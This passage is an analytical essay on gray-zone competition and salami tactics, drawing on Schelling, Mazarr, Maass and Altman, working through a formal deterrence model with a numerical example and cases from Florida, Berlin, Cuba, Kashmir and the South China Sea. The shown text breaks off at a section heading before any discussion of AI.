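# Gray-zone competition: rivalry without clear thresholds, from the South China Sea and Europe to AI

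## What is gray-zone competition, and what is a bright line?

Gray-zone competition is rivalry in which one state coerces another while deliberately keeping its acts below the level that would start an open war. Much of it happens at sea. For example, a Chinese frigate might chase a Philippine survey ship away from Reed Bank, in the South China Sea, without firing a shot. The Philippines would then lose, for that day at least, the use of waters it claims. Michael Mazarr's *Mastering the Gray Zone* (2015), a study for the U.S. Army War College, quotes this example from another analyst, along with a Chinese oil rig anchoring where Vietnam holds the economic rights and a Chinese platoon appearing on a pile of rocks near the Spratly Islands. Each act is hostile but too small to justify a war. The argument is that enough of them would change who controls the region.

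Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, identifies four features of gray-zone conflict. It pursues political objectives through integrated campaigns, so that a frigate, an oil rig and a fishing fleet, for example, all serve one plan. Its tools are mostly non-military, such as energy cut-offs, propaganda, cyberattacks, coast guards and support for another country's opposition or militias. The state that uses it tries to stay below the thresholds that would provoke a conventional military response. And it moves gradually, without a deadline for winning. Mazarr puts less weight on the tools than on the phased way a state combines them. He also distinguishes these campaigns from efforts to weaken a country before invading it, because a state waging a gray-zone campaign hopes to reach its goal without invading. He calls the evidence that governments have embraced these methods as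 a distinct strategy inconclusive, and notes that a weak state may use them because it has no choice.

A decade later, Richard Maass's *Legal Deterrence by Denial* (2025) defined gray-zone aggression as aggression short of war, by unconventional means, in ambiguous ways, for limited ends. The means include sabotage, cyberattack, propaganda and proxies (groups that act on a state's behalf). The ways are ambiguous because the aggressor tries to keep others from proving who acted. The ends are limited in that they do not directly threaten the other side's core interests, so its leaders can choose a milder response than military retaliation. This definition largely overlaps with Mazarr's, but Mazarr requires a campaign and gradual progress. A single burst of election interference therefore counts as gray-zone aggression for Maass, but for Mazarr only as part of a longer campaign. Maass also includes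 deniability in his definition, which fits a cyberattack better than a marked frigate, though he counts China's highly visible artificial islands among his cases.

European governments more often speak of hybrid operations, meaning a combination of sabotage, cyberattacks, disinformation, drone flights and proxy activity below open war. The military scholar Frank Hoffman, whom Mazarr quotes, had used "hybrid" for adversaries who mix conventional weapons, irregular tactics, terrorism and crime on the same battlefield. Mazarr considers that closer to conventional war than to an alternative to it. NATO later applied the word to Russia's actions in Ukraine. Hybrid operations in the current European sense are less violent than the warfare Hoffman described and fall inside the gray zone.

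The upper boundary of the gray zone is partly legal. The UN Charter lets a state defend itself by force against an "armed attack", and chasing off a survey ship hardly qualifies. Mazarr cites a controversial 1980s ruling in which the International Court of Justice held that Nicaraguan meddling in El Salvador did not justify the use of force in self-defence, and that American support for the rebels in Nicaragua broke international law. Maass adds that the law now defines aggression as a use of armed force, which leaves other kinds of aggression without a legal name. Governments can exploit these limits to seek the gains of war without its consequences.

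### Deterrence, escalation and attribution

Deterrence means preventing an act, either by threatening to punish it or by making it unlikely to succeed. Maass quotes an example of deterrence by punishment from the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, which says there is "no scenario" in which North Korea's regime could use nuclear weapons and survive. Deterrence by denial makes an attempt look like a waste of effort, for example by putting patrol boats around a reef or defending a computer network well. Deterrence by punishment is weak in the gray zone because a threat deters only if the other side believes it, and a threat to go to war over a survey ship is not believable.

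Extended deterrence, which is deterrence on behalf of an ally, has the same weakness even when the stakes are high. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that no one seemed to doubt that federal troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether American troops would defend France (the passage appears in Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff*, 2026). In the same book's chapter *The Art of Commitment*, he contrasted Churchill's promise to fight on the beaches, which nobody took for the result of a calculation, with Britain's declaration of war over Poland, which was a matter of policy. A state looking for gray-zone gains will do best where the protector's promise is weakest, so Maass expects it to target peripheral interests that no one has credibly committed to defend.

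Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Governments sometimes choose it, for instance by sending warships where they used to send the coast guard. Mazarr worries more about unintended escalation. A gray-zone campaign involves many provocations, any of which may go wrong. One of his examples is a pro-Russian militia shooting down an airliner over Ukraine.

That airliner, flight MH17, also shows why attribution matters, meaning establishing and publicly stating who carried out an act. According to Hal Brands, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Paradoxes of the Gray Zone* (2016), firm evidence of the separatists' responsibility cleared the way for harsher sanctions on Moscow. However, Maass points out that even an unconvincing denial can be useful because it gives arguments to those, at home and abroad, who oppose a stronger response. He adds that ambiguity can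 cause a government's own agencies to quarrel over which of them is in charge.

### Why "none" is easier to keep than "some"

A red line is a limit that one side declares, with a threatened response if the other crosses it. A bright line is a limit clear enough that both sides can see at once whether someone has crossed it, even if neither side has declared it. The American warning to North Korea is both, since a nuclear explosion leaves little room for argument about whether it happened. A warning against "unacceptable pressure" on an ally's fishermen would be a red line but not a bright one, because the two sides could disagree about what counts as unacceptable.

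In *Arms and Influence*, excerpted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), Schelling explains why bright lines can hold even between enemies in the middle of a war. They cannot negotiate detailed rules and bargain mostly through what they do, so a rule has to be simple enough for each side to recognise it in the other's conduct. "No gas" is simple enough, and Schelling points to the non-use of gas in the Second World War. "Some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and by whom, and whether it may be used only against soldiers, only by the defending side or only after a warning. Nuclear weapons raise the same problem. If ten are allowed, someone will ask why not eleven, and if one is allowed on a uniquely important bridge, there will soon be a second target almost as compelling. Every intermediate rule has a neighbour that is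 nearly as reasonable, but the step from zero to one is a difference of kind.

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) recalled how few people had expected this. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, wanted to break down what he called the "false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons, and in 1955 Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use them against strictly military targets as one would use a bullet. By the end of his administration, the smallest nuclear weapons could be weaker than the largest conventional bombs, so size alone no longer separated the two. The line between nuclear and conventional weapons held anyway, and it grew stronger over time. In 1964 President Johnson cited "19 peril-filled years" without nuclear use as a reason not to break the run. The Soviet Union later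 lost a war in Afghanistan, and Schelling never read or heard any public discussion of its using nuclear weapons there.

The line between conventional and nuclear war depended surprisingly little on declarations. Through the 1960s Moscow officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet it spent heavily on aircraft able to deliver conventional bombs, a capability useful only in a non-nuclear war.

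Bright lines can fade, and Schelling describes how people tried to preserve this one. Arms controllers opposed the neutron bomb, a small weapon that kills mainly by radiation, and "peaceful" nuclear explosions for digging canals and harbours, because they thought a tolerable exception would accustom the world to nuclear use. Schelling, following McGeorge Bundy's history of the bomb, suggests that Dulles, by contrast, discussed atomic strikes to save the besieged French at Dien Bien Phu partly because they would make later use acceptable.

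The gray zone has no such zero. "No coercion" cannot be the rule, because states constantly press each other through trade, diplomacy and patrols, and "some coercion" again raises the questions of how much, where and in what circumstances. The nearest thing to a bright line is at the upper end of the gray zone, where one state's uniformed forces openly attack another's. Schelling counts nationality and national territory among the all-or-none distinctions, and he uses the Korean War to show how seriously enemies can take them. The Americans did not bomb airbases in China, on the understanding that Chinese bombing raids started from North Korea, so Chinese aircraft flying from Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets.

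### Does the term mean anything?

Critics have objected to the phrase "gray zone" almost since it became popular. In *50 Shades of Gray*, Adam Elkus (2015) complained that people applied it to Russia's seizure of Crimea, Boko Haram's terrorism in Nigeria, the factional fighting over Syrian cities and territorial disputes in the South China Sea, and that no useful idea could cover all of them. He thought older ideas, such as limited war and compellence, would do. Limited war is combat that governments restrain for political reasons, as nearly all governments do to some degree. Compellence means hurting an opponent, and threatening worse, until he does what you want. Elkus considered it common sense to keep one's misdeeds below an opponent's threshold. He cited Pakistan, which sponsored insurgents against Soviet forces in Afghanistan and against India because it expected that neither would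 respond with open war.

Brands agreed that the term had become too broad. He refused to put the Islamic State's conquests and publicized atrocities in the same category as China's carefully calibrated expansion at sea, and he recommended Mazarr's narrower account because it excludes some cases. Mazarr replied directly to Elkus in RAND's *Struggle in the Gray Zone and World Order* (2015). In his rejoinder, War on the Rocks' *Abandon All Hope, Ye Who Enter Here* (2015), Elkus took Mazarr to have conceded the main points and still considered the concept "hopelessly muddled".

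The more searching criticism came later, in Lukas Milevski's *When Does Gray Zone Confrontation End?* (2024), an article in a journal of the U.S. National Defense University. Milevski dismisses the complaint that the concept isn't new, because the better gray-zone theorists never claimed it was. He objects instead that they list features rather than give a concise definition, and that they assume anything of strategic importance must be less than peaceful. He wonders whether they would say the same of American pressure on ASML, a Dutch semiconductor company, to stop doing business with China. He also thinks that picturing the gray zone as a place with its own rules commits defenders to those rules. Those rules exclude the escalation that might settle the confrontation, so he thinks the concept doesn't explain how anyone wins.

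The criticism about definition seems exaggerated. Brands defined the gray zone in one sentence in 2016, as coercive and aggressive activity that its author deliberately keeps below conventional conflict, and Maass's definition is shorter still. The ASML example is harder to dismiss. Mazarr himself, in a passage that Milevski quotes, admitted that gray-zone strategies can be hard to tell from aggressive versions of ordinary diplomacy, and he distinguished them by their coherence, intentionality and urgency. All three are matters of degree, and an outsider has to guess at the intentions. Hudson Institute's *It's a Gray, Gray World* helps somewhat by arguing that Russia does develop operational concepts for non-kinetic tools (those that use no physical force) below the threshold of conventional conflict. Milevski grants that some Russian theory puts a stage of hostile subversion between peace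 and war, but he doubts that Western writers have bothered to learn its logic.

The best defence of the term is that a loose category may help the officials and theorists who use it, who are trying, in words that Milevski reports, to "get a handle on what is going on". A U.S. Army War College Press foreword took much the same view, calling "gray zone" and "hybrid" poor labels but treating the measures themselves as real. That is probably enough to justify the term, since a frigate chasing a survey ship is doing the same thing whatever we call it. Some of the vagueness is also in the conduct itself, because rivals who have never agreed how much pressure is tolerable will contest the limit through their actions. Elkus himself remarks that there is nothing eternal or fixed about the threshold between peace and war, and if it can move, the direction matters a good deal.

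### How restraint can wear away beneath a limit that holds

Rivals' competition has an upper limit, set by the kind of act they still avoid, such as open attack by uniformed forces. This limit either holds or breaks. Russia broke it in Ukraine with its full-scale invasion in February 2022. Below the limit, competition can change by degrees in how often acts occur, how severe they are, how far they reach (into new places or new kinds of target) and how many go unanswered. Competition is bounded when the limit holds and the acts below it do not steadily grow worse. Restraint erodes when acts that states once avoided become routine and go unanswered.

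The upper limit can hold while all four measures deteriorate. Suppose a coast guard turns its water cannon on a neighbour's supply boats twice in a year, at one reef, and each time the neighbour protests and sends an escort. Ten years later, the coast guard does this every week, at five reefs, and also rams the boats. The neighbour now protests only by form letter and no longer sends escorts. No warship has fired on another in that time, so a count of wars alone would show no change.

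Real cases will be messier, partly because the measures may not move together and are hard to interpret. The number of known incidents rises when a government starts looking for them or publishing what it finds, and falls when an attacker gets better at hiding. An act that seems to have gone unanswered may have drawn a secret response. Responses still matter because they shape expectations. Maass describes international norms as always open to erosion or reinforcement, depending on how states contest them. Johnson's nineteen years served as a precedent for restraint, and ten years of unopposed ramming would presumably set a precedent for more ramming.

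Brands argued in 2016 that American power and alliances had generally deterred flagrant aggression, and that states wanting to change the existing order therefore took small, ambiguous steps. Over time, these steps could corrode norms such as non-aggression and freedom of navigation. Mazarr thought this method was more self-limiting. A campaign strong enough to make real gains is likely to provoke the response it was meant to avoid, while one quiet enough to escape a response may not gain much. Responses should therefore grow stronger soon after campaigns become more severe. But he also thought that a government might decide to escalate past the gray zone's upper limit if it had spent years on gradual pressure with little to show for it and regarded the objective as vital.

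## Why do small steps succeed where one large step would be resisted?

In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling traced the method to children. A parent tells a child to stay out of the water, so the child sits on the bank and puts his feet in, which isn't quite disobedience. If nobody objects, he stands up, then wades, then wades a little deeper, and soon the parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight. No step was much worse than what the parent had just let pass. Schelling thought the superpowers wore away each other's spheres of influence in the same way. An intruder starts "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and enlarges the intrusion by degrees, so the defender never faces the sudden challenge it had promised to meet.

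The intruder also risks little. If it meets resistance, it can call the trespass a mistake or blame someone who exceeded his orders, and withdraw without seeming to back down. If it meets none, the defender's commitment begins to look, in Schelling's phrase, "porous and infirm". Jackson (2016), in *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*, gives the example of North Korea, whose small attacks on the South probe the American alliance there while staying, as far as Pyongyang can judge, below the level at which the allies would retaliate.

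Advancing by small steps is called salami tactics. Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, traces the term to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader, who claimed in the late 1940s to have beaten his rivals by inducing them to cut off ever larger pieces of their own party. Maass uses it for repeated, limited faits accomplis within a lasting rivalry, each too small to provoke major retaliation. A fait accompli is a change that one side makes without the other's consent, and that the other must then accept or try to reverse, such as building a fort on a reef or moving a border fence overnight. The rivalry makes a reef or a fence more important than it would otherwise be, because it becomes a sign of who is gaining.

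The political scientist Dan Altman's *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (2018) explains the fait accompli with an armed criminal who meets a rich man. The criminal can shoot the man and take his wallet, which is brute force, or threaten to shoot unless he hands it over, which is coercion. He can also grab the wallet and bet that the man won't attack him to get it back. The grab only requires a victim who would rather lose the wallet than start a fight, so the criminal doesn't have to defeat anyone or make a believable threat. Once he has the wallet, the victim must decide whether to start the fight. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, whom Maass quotes, wrote of states in this position that "the former defender is now the potential challenger".

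### The choice to accept or retaliate

Maass models this as a game with two moves. A state decides whether to launch a fait accompli or leave things as they are. If it acts, its rival decides whether to accept the result or retaliate. Acting costs the state c and gives it influence worth i, which the rival loses, because Maass assumes that both sides see influence in the region as zero-sum. The rival may also fear further losses, x_R, and the state may hope for further gains, x_S. These can differ, since the rival doesn't know the state's plans.

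If the rival retaliates, it loses r, inflicts a punishment u on the state, and has a probability v of reversing the grab. It can retaliate by going to war, imposing sanctions or hitting back somewhere else, whereas many earlier models of crisis bargaining let it choose only between war and acquiescence.

If the rival accepts, it loses i + x_R. If it retaliates, it pays r for certain, and with probability 1 − v the attempt fails and it loses i + x_R as well. Accepting is therefore the better choice when

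r > v(i + x_R)

In words, the rival gives way when retaliation costs more than the present and future influence it could expect to save.

That line mostly explains why small steps succeed. A smaller step makes i smaller, but the rival's expected harm from retaliating doesn't shrink in proportion. A government that risks war with a nuclear power runs much the same risk over one reef as over ten. The rival will fight if the state takes everything at once, because i is then so large. But if the state divides the same gain into small enough steps, the rival does better to accept each one, and almost the only thing that could make it resist is x_R, its fear of further losses.

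The state, for its part, acts when

(1 − v(1 − p))(i + x_S) > c + (1 − p)u

where p is the probability that the rival will accept. If the state is sure of acceptance, the condition shrinks to i + x_S > c, so that the gains now and later only have to be worth the trouble. Putting this together with the rival's condition, Maass obtains r > v(c + x_R − x_S) and derives from it five circumstances that favour salami tactics. Retaliation is expensive, the change is hard to reverse, and making it is cheap. The rival has little fear of further grabs, and the state expects that there will be some. An aggressor in the ideal position plans to take a great deal more and has persuaded its rival that it won't.

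The size of the step, i, drops out of the combined formula, so it isn't among the five. It remains in the rival's condition, and Maass also includes it in his definition of the tactic. The combined formula could hold even for a grab so large that the rival would certainly fight, so it supplements the two separate conditions but can't replace them.

A state may go ahead even when it is sure the rival will retaliate. It will do so if (1 − v)(i + x_S) > c + u, which can hold when the punishment is bearable and reversal is unlikely. Maass thinks this explains why Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 even though it could foresee sanctions.

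### Florida, one district at a time

Maass's historical case is the American acquisition of Florida. Thomas Jefferson tried to buy it in 1802. His successors, James Madison and James Monroe, took it in pieces. In 1810 Madison sent an agent, William Wykoff, to tell the people of West Florida that the United States would welcome them if they separated from Spain. Rebels seized the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge that September, and a month later Madison announced the annexation of the district. American forces took Mobile in 1813. Another agent, George Mathews, had gathered 70 Georgians and nine Floridians who called themselves Patriots. In March 1812 they captured a border town and Amelia Island. When Britain protested, Madison disavowed Mathews, but he told the governor of Georgia not to make the Patriots give the land back. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson, whom Monroe's government had sent against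 the Seminoles, captured every remaining Spanish fort except St. Augustine. Monroe said Jackson had exceeded his orders. Spain agreed to cede Florida the following year.

All five circumstances were present. Spain could hardly risk retaliating, because its American empire was in revolt and a war with the United States might have destroyed it. The European powers agreed in October 1818 to refuse it military aid, and that December John Quincy Adams, the secretary of state, startled the Spanish negotiator by threatening to recognise the Latin American republics. Spain also had little chance of restoring its authority in Florida once the rebels and Jackson had dismantled it. Adams warned that without an early agreement Spain "would not have the possession of Florida to give us". The Americans had committed few resources, relying on a few agents, local rebels and frontier militia, and the garrisons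 that Jackson attacked at St. Marks and Pensacola surrendered without a fight.

To calm Spanish fears, Washington blamed renegades for the seizures and claimed self-defence. It also offered a firm western boundary with Spanish Mexico, which became Spain's main demand in the negotiations. But the promise was unreliable, and six years after the United States renounced its claim to Texas, Adams told the American minister in Mexico to raise the possibility of moving the border.

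Maass chose Florida because it fits his model closely, so the case shows how the tactic works but doesn't test whether the theory is right. It is also unclear how much the slicing itself achieved. Spain was so weak that it might have lost Florida to a single attack, and Jefferson did consider conquest under cover of an alliance with Britain. Some of the reasons for moving gradually had to do with Congress and Britain rather than Spain. During the War of 1812, a Southern attempt to authorise the seizure of Florida narrowly failed in the Senate, and only a reduced bill covering Mobile passed. Madison disowned Mathews because Britain protested. Small steps, it seems, can avoid resistance from sceptics at home and from third parties, as well as from the rival.

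### A worked example

In a hypothetical dispute, a defender holds something worth 100. Retaliating uses up resources worth 12 and succeeds half the time. If the rival takes all 100 at once, retaliating saves 50 on average, which is more than the 12 it uses up, so the defender resists.

Now suppose the rival takes 5 at a time, in 20 slices. Resisting a single slice saves 2.5 on average, far below 12, so it makes sense only if yielding now would lead to larger losses later. Let q be the defender's estimate of the chance that yielding loses everything that is left. When the rival takes the first slice, 95 remains, so the defender should resist if 0.5 × (5 + 95q) is more than 12. That is true whenever q is above 0.2, so a suspicion only slightly stronger than one in five that the rival wants everything is enough to justify fighting over a small slice.

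By the sixteenth slice the rival already has 75, and taking this slice would leave 20. The condition becomes 0.5 × (5 + 20q) > 12, so q must exceed 0.95. From the seventeenth slice onward no value of q is high enough, so even a defender certain of losing the rest does better not to resist.

| Slice | Left after this slice | The defender should resist if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 0.20 |
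| 5 | 75 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.38 |
| 15 | 25 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 20 | 0.95 |
| 17 | 15 | (never) |

With each slice, the defender learns more about its rival but has less left to defend. Whether it ever fights depends on whether it learns faster than it loses what it is defending. Suppose a defender's estimate, q, starts at 0.10 and rises by 0.05 with every slice. It resists at the fourth slice, when its estimate has reached 0.25 and the condition requires a little under 0.24. Another defender starts at the same point but raises its estimate by only 0.02 each time. At the tenth slice its estimate is 0.28 but would have to be 0.38 for it to resist. At the sixteenth it is 0.40 and would have to be 0.95. This defender loses everything even though, by its own estimates, it makes no mistake at any single step. An unconvincing denial or a year's pause can therefore help the aggressor just by slowing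 the growth of suspicion.

The example's biggest omission is reputation. Suppose that by giving way the defender would also lose 10 elsewhere, because other rivals would grow bolder or allies would lose faith in its promises, and that resisting would avoid this loss even if it failed to recover the slice. Resisting would then be worth 2.5 + 10, which is more than 12 even when q is zero, and the defender would fight for every slice, including the last. Maass expects protectors to lack the will to intervene against salami tactics unless their leaders care more about their reputation for defending others than about the material stakes. Allies also affect the calculation in other ways. They may share the burden of retaliating or refuse to join in, and a protector values a reef differently from the country whose fishermen use it.

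The example also keeps r and v fixed. In a real dispute, the challenger may use the ground it has already taken as a base, making the next retaliation more dangerous and less likely to succeed, or the defender may use the time between steps to arm. The example treats yielding as final, though a defender that gives up one slice can still resist the next. Being able to resist later is part of the trap, because waiting seems to give up little at each step while the level of suspicion needed to justify a fight keeps rising.

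### Land grabs since 1918

The best evidence that such grabs are common comes from territory, where it is relatively easy to see who gained what. Altman sorted states' attempts to take land from one another into the same three types as the ways of getting a wallet. He counts attempts to conquer whole states as brute force, land given up under threat as coercion, and attempts to seize a small part of a state, or land grabs, as faits accomplis. Altman's *By fait accompli, not coercion* (2017) found 112 land grabs that seized territory between 1918 and 2016. According to Maass, that research shows that states were roughly nine times as likely to gain territory by fait accompli as by coercive threat, which would mean about a dozen successful threats in a century. In *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* (2022), an interview about an article that draws on Altman's work, Colas gives 65 land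 grabs after 1945 and only four cases in which one state absorbed another completely by force.

Altman's figures may understate coercion, because a threat that wins a quiet concession leaves less of a trace than troops on an island. Because they compare gains, they also don't show how often either method succeeds. And they include land grabs whether they stood alone or belonged to a series. Jackson distinguishes gradual faits accomplis, among which he places Schelling's salami tactics, from decisive ones, in which a state takes what it wants in one move. Altman's figures are strong evidence that limited seizures often work, but weaker evidence that a state can repeat them until it has everything.

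The places seized are mostly minor. Kofman (2020), in *Getting the Fait Accompli Problem Right in U.S. Strategy*, describes the cases as mainly small islands, rugged and thinly populated land, or covert infiltration of mountains, and he calls Crimea an outlier because of its size. Most involve old disputes where the border is ill-defined or the aggressor believes the land is rightfully its own. He concludes that the record offers little support for the scenarios that occupied American planners, in which Russia overruns the Baltic states or China takes Taiwan and presents Washington with an accomplished fact. His argument fits the model well, because conquering a whole country means war from the first day and cannot be divided into steps too small to fight over.

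Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that the material or ethnic value of the land largely fails to explain why states seize such tiny areas and sometimes fight over them. Actors often seize territory to be seen seizing it, and Altman and Lee trace many attempts to the career incentives of military officers. *Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means*, which combines statistical tests with cases such as the Falklands, finds that growing domestic turbulence leads governments to grab land, including in ways that carry a higher risk of escalation.

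If they are right, the defender's problem is harder than the worked example suggests. In that example, each slice was evidence of how much the rival wanted. But when a colonel plans a grab to win a promotion, or a president plans one to win an election, the defender learns little about whether the government wants the rest. A defender that treats the grab as the start of a campaign may fight over something that would have ended there, but if it gets used to ignoring such grabs, it may miss a real campaign.

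### How challengers get around a line

Defenders draw red lines to stop faits accomplis, and challengers look for weaknesses in those lines. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, uses this contest to explain crises in general. He thinks that states often win by finding a gap in the other side's line and taking as much as they can through it without overtly firing on anyone. He disputes the established view that a crisis is a test of resolve, won by the side with the more credible threats. The weaknesses that make a line vulnerable are all, in essence, types of gray area. He found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a geographical one, either an island awkwardly placed between two countries' core territories or an ambiguous stretch of border.

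One of his two Cold War cases is the Berlin Blockade of 1948–49. Berlin lay deep inside the Soviet occupation zone of Germany, and the United States, Britain and France controlled its western sectors. In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals that supplied those sectors. It didn't have to shoot anyone to do this. The Western powers could have sent an armed convoy, but at a barricade the convoy would have had to open fire or turn round. Instead they flew the supplies in, since the blockade had left the air routes open. Now the Soviets could prevail only by shooting at unarmed transport planes, and they chose not to. Moscow lifted the blockade in May 1949.

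During the Berlin blockade, each side repeatedly arranged matters so that the other would have to fire first. *Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics*, a South Asian Voices review of a later article by Altman, describes his two ways of advancing without crossing a line. A challenger can go around the line, as the airlift did, or act in a gray area where it isn't obvious that anyone has crossed it. The review also separates a fait accompli, which takes the disputed thing, from imposed pressure, such as the blockade, which creates a situation that harms the other side more each day it lasts.

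In the other case, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the gap was in what the United States knew. President Kennedy warned in September that the gravest issues would arise if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. His warning did not cover the anti-aircraft missiles the Soviets were already delivering, which left room for a large military build-up. Moscow then shipped nuclear missiles in secret, intending to reveal them once they were in place. An American spy plane photographed them in October, before the work was complete. Kennedy announced a naval quarantine, under which Soviet captains had to stop or run a line of warships, and the ships carrying weapons turned back. But the quarantine also had a gap, because it did nothing about the missiles already in Cuba, where construction continued.

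The Cuban missile crisis only partly fits the theory. Finding ways round each other's lines explains much of how the two governments manoeuvred, but the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles because of traditional coercion and bargaining. Kennedy threatened to attack, promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The crisis was also a contest over military position, which Kofman considers typical of faits accomplis between nuclear powers. In Maass's terms, the Soviet step was too big, because nuclear missiles so close to Florida were a loss that Washington would run great risks to reverse.

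The same reasoning applies beyond territorial disputes. A state that wants to stop another from building a nuclear bomb can forbid it to enrich uranium, construct a weapon or test one. Altman and Miller examine the weaknesses in such red lines that a government can exploit to advance its programme while limiting the punishment. A ban on testing, for example, would leave it free to do nearly everything else.

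Another kind of gray area is uncertainty about who is acting. Altman thinks Pakistan uses militants against India to exploit doubt about who is attacking. The reviewer in South Asian Voices accepts that the doubt exists but thinks it explains little about India's restraint. After militants attacked the Indian parliament in December 2001, India mobilised its army and then held back, which the reviewer attributes mainly to Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The general objection is that Altman's theory needs both sides to treat the first use of force as a serious line, and India and Pakistan have crossed that line many times. The theory does seem to work best where both sides share at least one limit that neither is willing to break.

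### When the bet fails

Of the 36 island seizures Altman counted between 1918 and 2018, only Argentina's seizure of the Falklands in 1982 led to war. No third party fired a shot to defend the victims in that period, which is discouraging for small countries that rely on a protector. But faits accomplis in general have been riskier. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his book *Taking Territory*, reports that miscalculated ones have sparked many of the wars since 1945. The book covers 175 attempts at conquest from 1918 to 2024.

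Pakistan has more than once misjudged how India would respond to a small step. In 1965 it infiltrated Kashmir, and India sent its army across the international border into Pakistani Punjab. In 1999, after both countries had tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed the line that divides Kashmir and occupied mountain positions near Kargil. India attacked as soon as it discovered them, though only in that sector and on its own side of the line, and Pakistan lost what it had taken. The two armies had crossed the limit on open fighting, but a higher limit held. South Asian Voices notes that several scholars credit Pakistan's nuclear weapons with India's decision not to widen the war. In 2018, Altman listed only two occasions on which nuclear powers had fought each other: Kargil and the 1969 clash between China and the Soviet Union over Zhenbao, an island in a border river.

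A land grab can fail without leading to war. Colas, citing Altman's research, writes that a vigorous military response while the grab is still under way is often enough to defeat it. He reasons that a government that grabs a small piece in the hope of avoiding war shows that it doesn't want the piece enough to fight a war for it. He also notes that most land grabs since 1990 have targeted places without a garrison, although it isn't clear whether troops deter grabs or states simply post troops in the places they value.

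Maass expects salami tactics to fail when the aggressor misjudges how much the defender values the target. But even the defender may not know how much it does. Argentina did not expect Britain to send a fleet to the Falklands in 1982, and Kofman remarks that the British navy arguably didn't expect it either. Britain had given Argentina little reason to believe it would fight for the islands, and decided to do so only after losing them.

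## What has China gained in the South China Sea, and what has it held back from?

Since 2012 China has taken control of one shoal in the South China Sea, turned seven reefs into military bases and sent hundreds of ships into waters where its neighbours fish and drill. Unlike Argentina's invasion of the Falklands, these moves have not led any of the countries affected to go to war.

China claims almost the whole South China Sea and marks its claim on maps with the nine-dash line. Vietnam, the Philippines, Malaysia, Brunei and Taiwan claim parts of the same area. Five governments occupy nearly 70 reefs and islets there, according to *Island Tracker*, a database that the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI) in Washington builds from satellite images. The Philippines claims a group of the Spratly Islands and, further north, Scarborough Shoal (Shidore 2025, a brief for the Quincy Institute,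 an American think tank). Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state controls fishing, drilling and scientific research in an exclusive economic zone that can reach 200 nautical miles from its coast. Most clashes between Chinese and Philippine ships happen inside the Philippine zone.

In 2013 the Philippines took China to arbitration under the convention. The tribunal ruled in July 2016 that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to the resources inside the nine-dash line. It also found that Second Thomas Shoal, in the Spratlys, lies in the Philippine zone, and that China had unlawfully stopped Filipinos from fishing at Scarborough. China took no part in the case and has rejected the ruling ever since. In March 2026 its embassy in Manila again argued that the award was "null and void" because the Philippines had gone to arbitration without China's consent,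 and China had formally excluded compulsory settlement of such disputes (Daily Tribune, *China rejects WPS ruling anew*, 2026). The embassy also asked whether the award gave Scarborough to the Philippines. It didn't, because the convention doesn't settle who owns land, but that doesn't affect the finding about fishing.

### Ships that are not warships

China presses its claim mainly with its coast guard. Its cutters patrol reefs, follow foreign vessels, order them by radio to leave and steer across their bows, forcing them to turn away or risk a collision. If a vessel keeps coming, the cutters may use water cannon, which can break windows and bend railings but seldom sink a ship. As in the Berlin blockade, the other side must give way or do something that looks like starting a fight.

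The maritime militia consists of fishing boats and other civilian-looking vessels that act for the state. AMTI's *All Together Now* distinguishes a professional militia from the larger Spratly Backbone Fishing Fleet, whose civilian boats mostly lie at anchor. On an average day in 2025, AMTI counted 241 militia vessels around 12 reefs, the most in any year it has measured, though only slightly more than the 232 in 2024. Nearly half were at two reefs, Mischief and Whitsun. AMTI suspects that the Backbone boats are becoming less useful to China now that foreigners know they aren't there to fish.

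Chinese navy ships usually stay some distance behind the coast guard. SCSPI, a Chinese think tank that studies the South China Sea, argues that China's reliance on the coast guard instead of the navy shows restraint, and that more patrols mean firmer administration, not militarization. A cutter is less threatening than a destroyer, but it can also keep a neighbour's fisheries vessels out of a shoal every day of the year, which a destroyer could hardly do without causing a crisis.

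### Scarborough Shoal and the new islands

Scarborough Shoal is a ring of reef around a lagoon, roughly 120 nautical miles west of the Philippine island of Luzon. The Philippines had no garrison there. In April 2012 a Philippine warship found Chinese fishing boats at the shoal and tried to arrest their crews, but Chinese government ships moved in between. The stand-off lasted until June, when the Philippine ships left. No one had fired a shot. Manila believed that American mediators had arranged for both sides to withdraw, but Beijing denied this and its ships stayed. China's coast guard has kept a permanent presence there since, according to AMTI's *Holding the Line* (2025).

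From 2013, China dredged sand onto seven reefs it already held in the Spratlys. This created 3,200 acres of new land, according to Defense News' *China appears set on militarizing another reef in the South China Sea* (2026). In September 2015, Xi Jinping said at the White House that China did not intend to militarize the islands. China went on to install radar, hangars for combat aircraft, and anti-aircraft and anti-ship missiles. Zhang's *South China Sea* lists these for both the Spratlys and the Paracels, a group further north. In Maass's model, assurances like Xi's make salami tactics easier.

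The bases also made later resistance harder. Chinese cutters and militia boats can shelter and refuel a few hours from the reefs they patrol, while Philippine ships have to sail from home ports. Nobody has seriously proposed removing the islands by force. In the model, v, the chance of reversing the change, is close to zero.

### The fight over a grounded ship

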